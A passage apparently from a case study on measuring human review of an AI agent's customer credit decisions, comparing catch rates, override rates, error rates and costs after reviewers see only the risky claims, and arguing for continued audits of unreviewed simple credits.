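| Catch rate on reviewed credits | Audit and seeded errors | 80% | 90% |
| False-override rate on reviewed credits | Audit | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Final error rate | Audit | 2% | 1.8% |
| Handoff failures | Handoff records | 6% | 2% |
| Cost of reviews and errors | $4 a review, $100 an error | $6,000 | $2,800 |

The override rate has more than tripled because reviewers now see only the claims on which the agent is often wrong. The agent makes as many errors as before. A manager with a target for low overrides would have rejected this change to the review process.

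The catch rate could also mislead if the desk reported it alone. Reviewers have more time for each credit and catch 36 of the 40 errors they see, instead of 32. But nobody catches the 10 errors in simple credits anymore, so the share of all errors that people catch has fallen from 80% to 72%. The final error rate is only slightly lower than before, and the desk's audit would probably be too small to confirm the improvement. Almost all of the saving comes from doing 750 fewer reviews.

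The desk needs to keep auditing simple credits, because a new version of the agent could start getting them wrong without any reviewer seeing the errors. The desk could use some of the time it has saved to connect the list of replacement prices, and then test whether the agent makes fewer than 40 errors a week on damaged goods.
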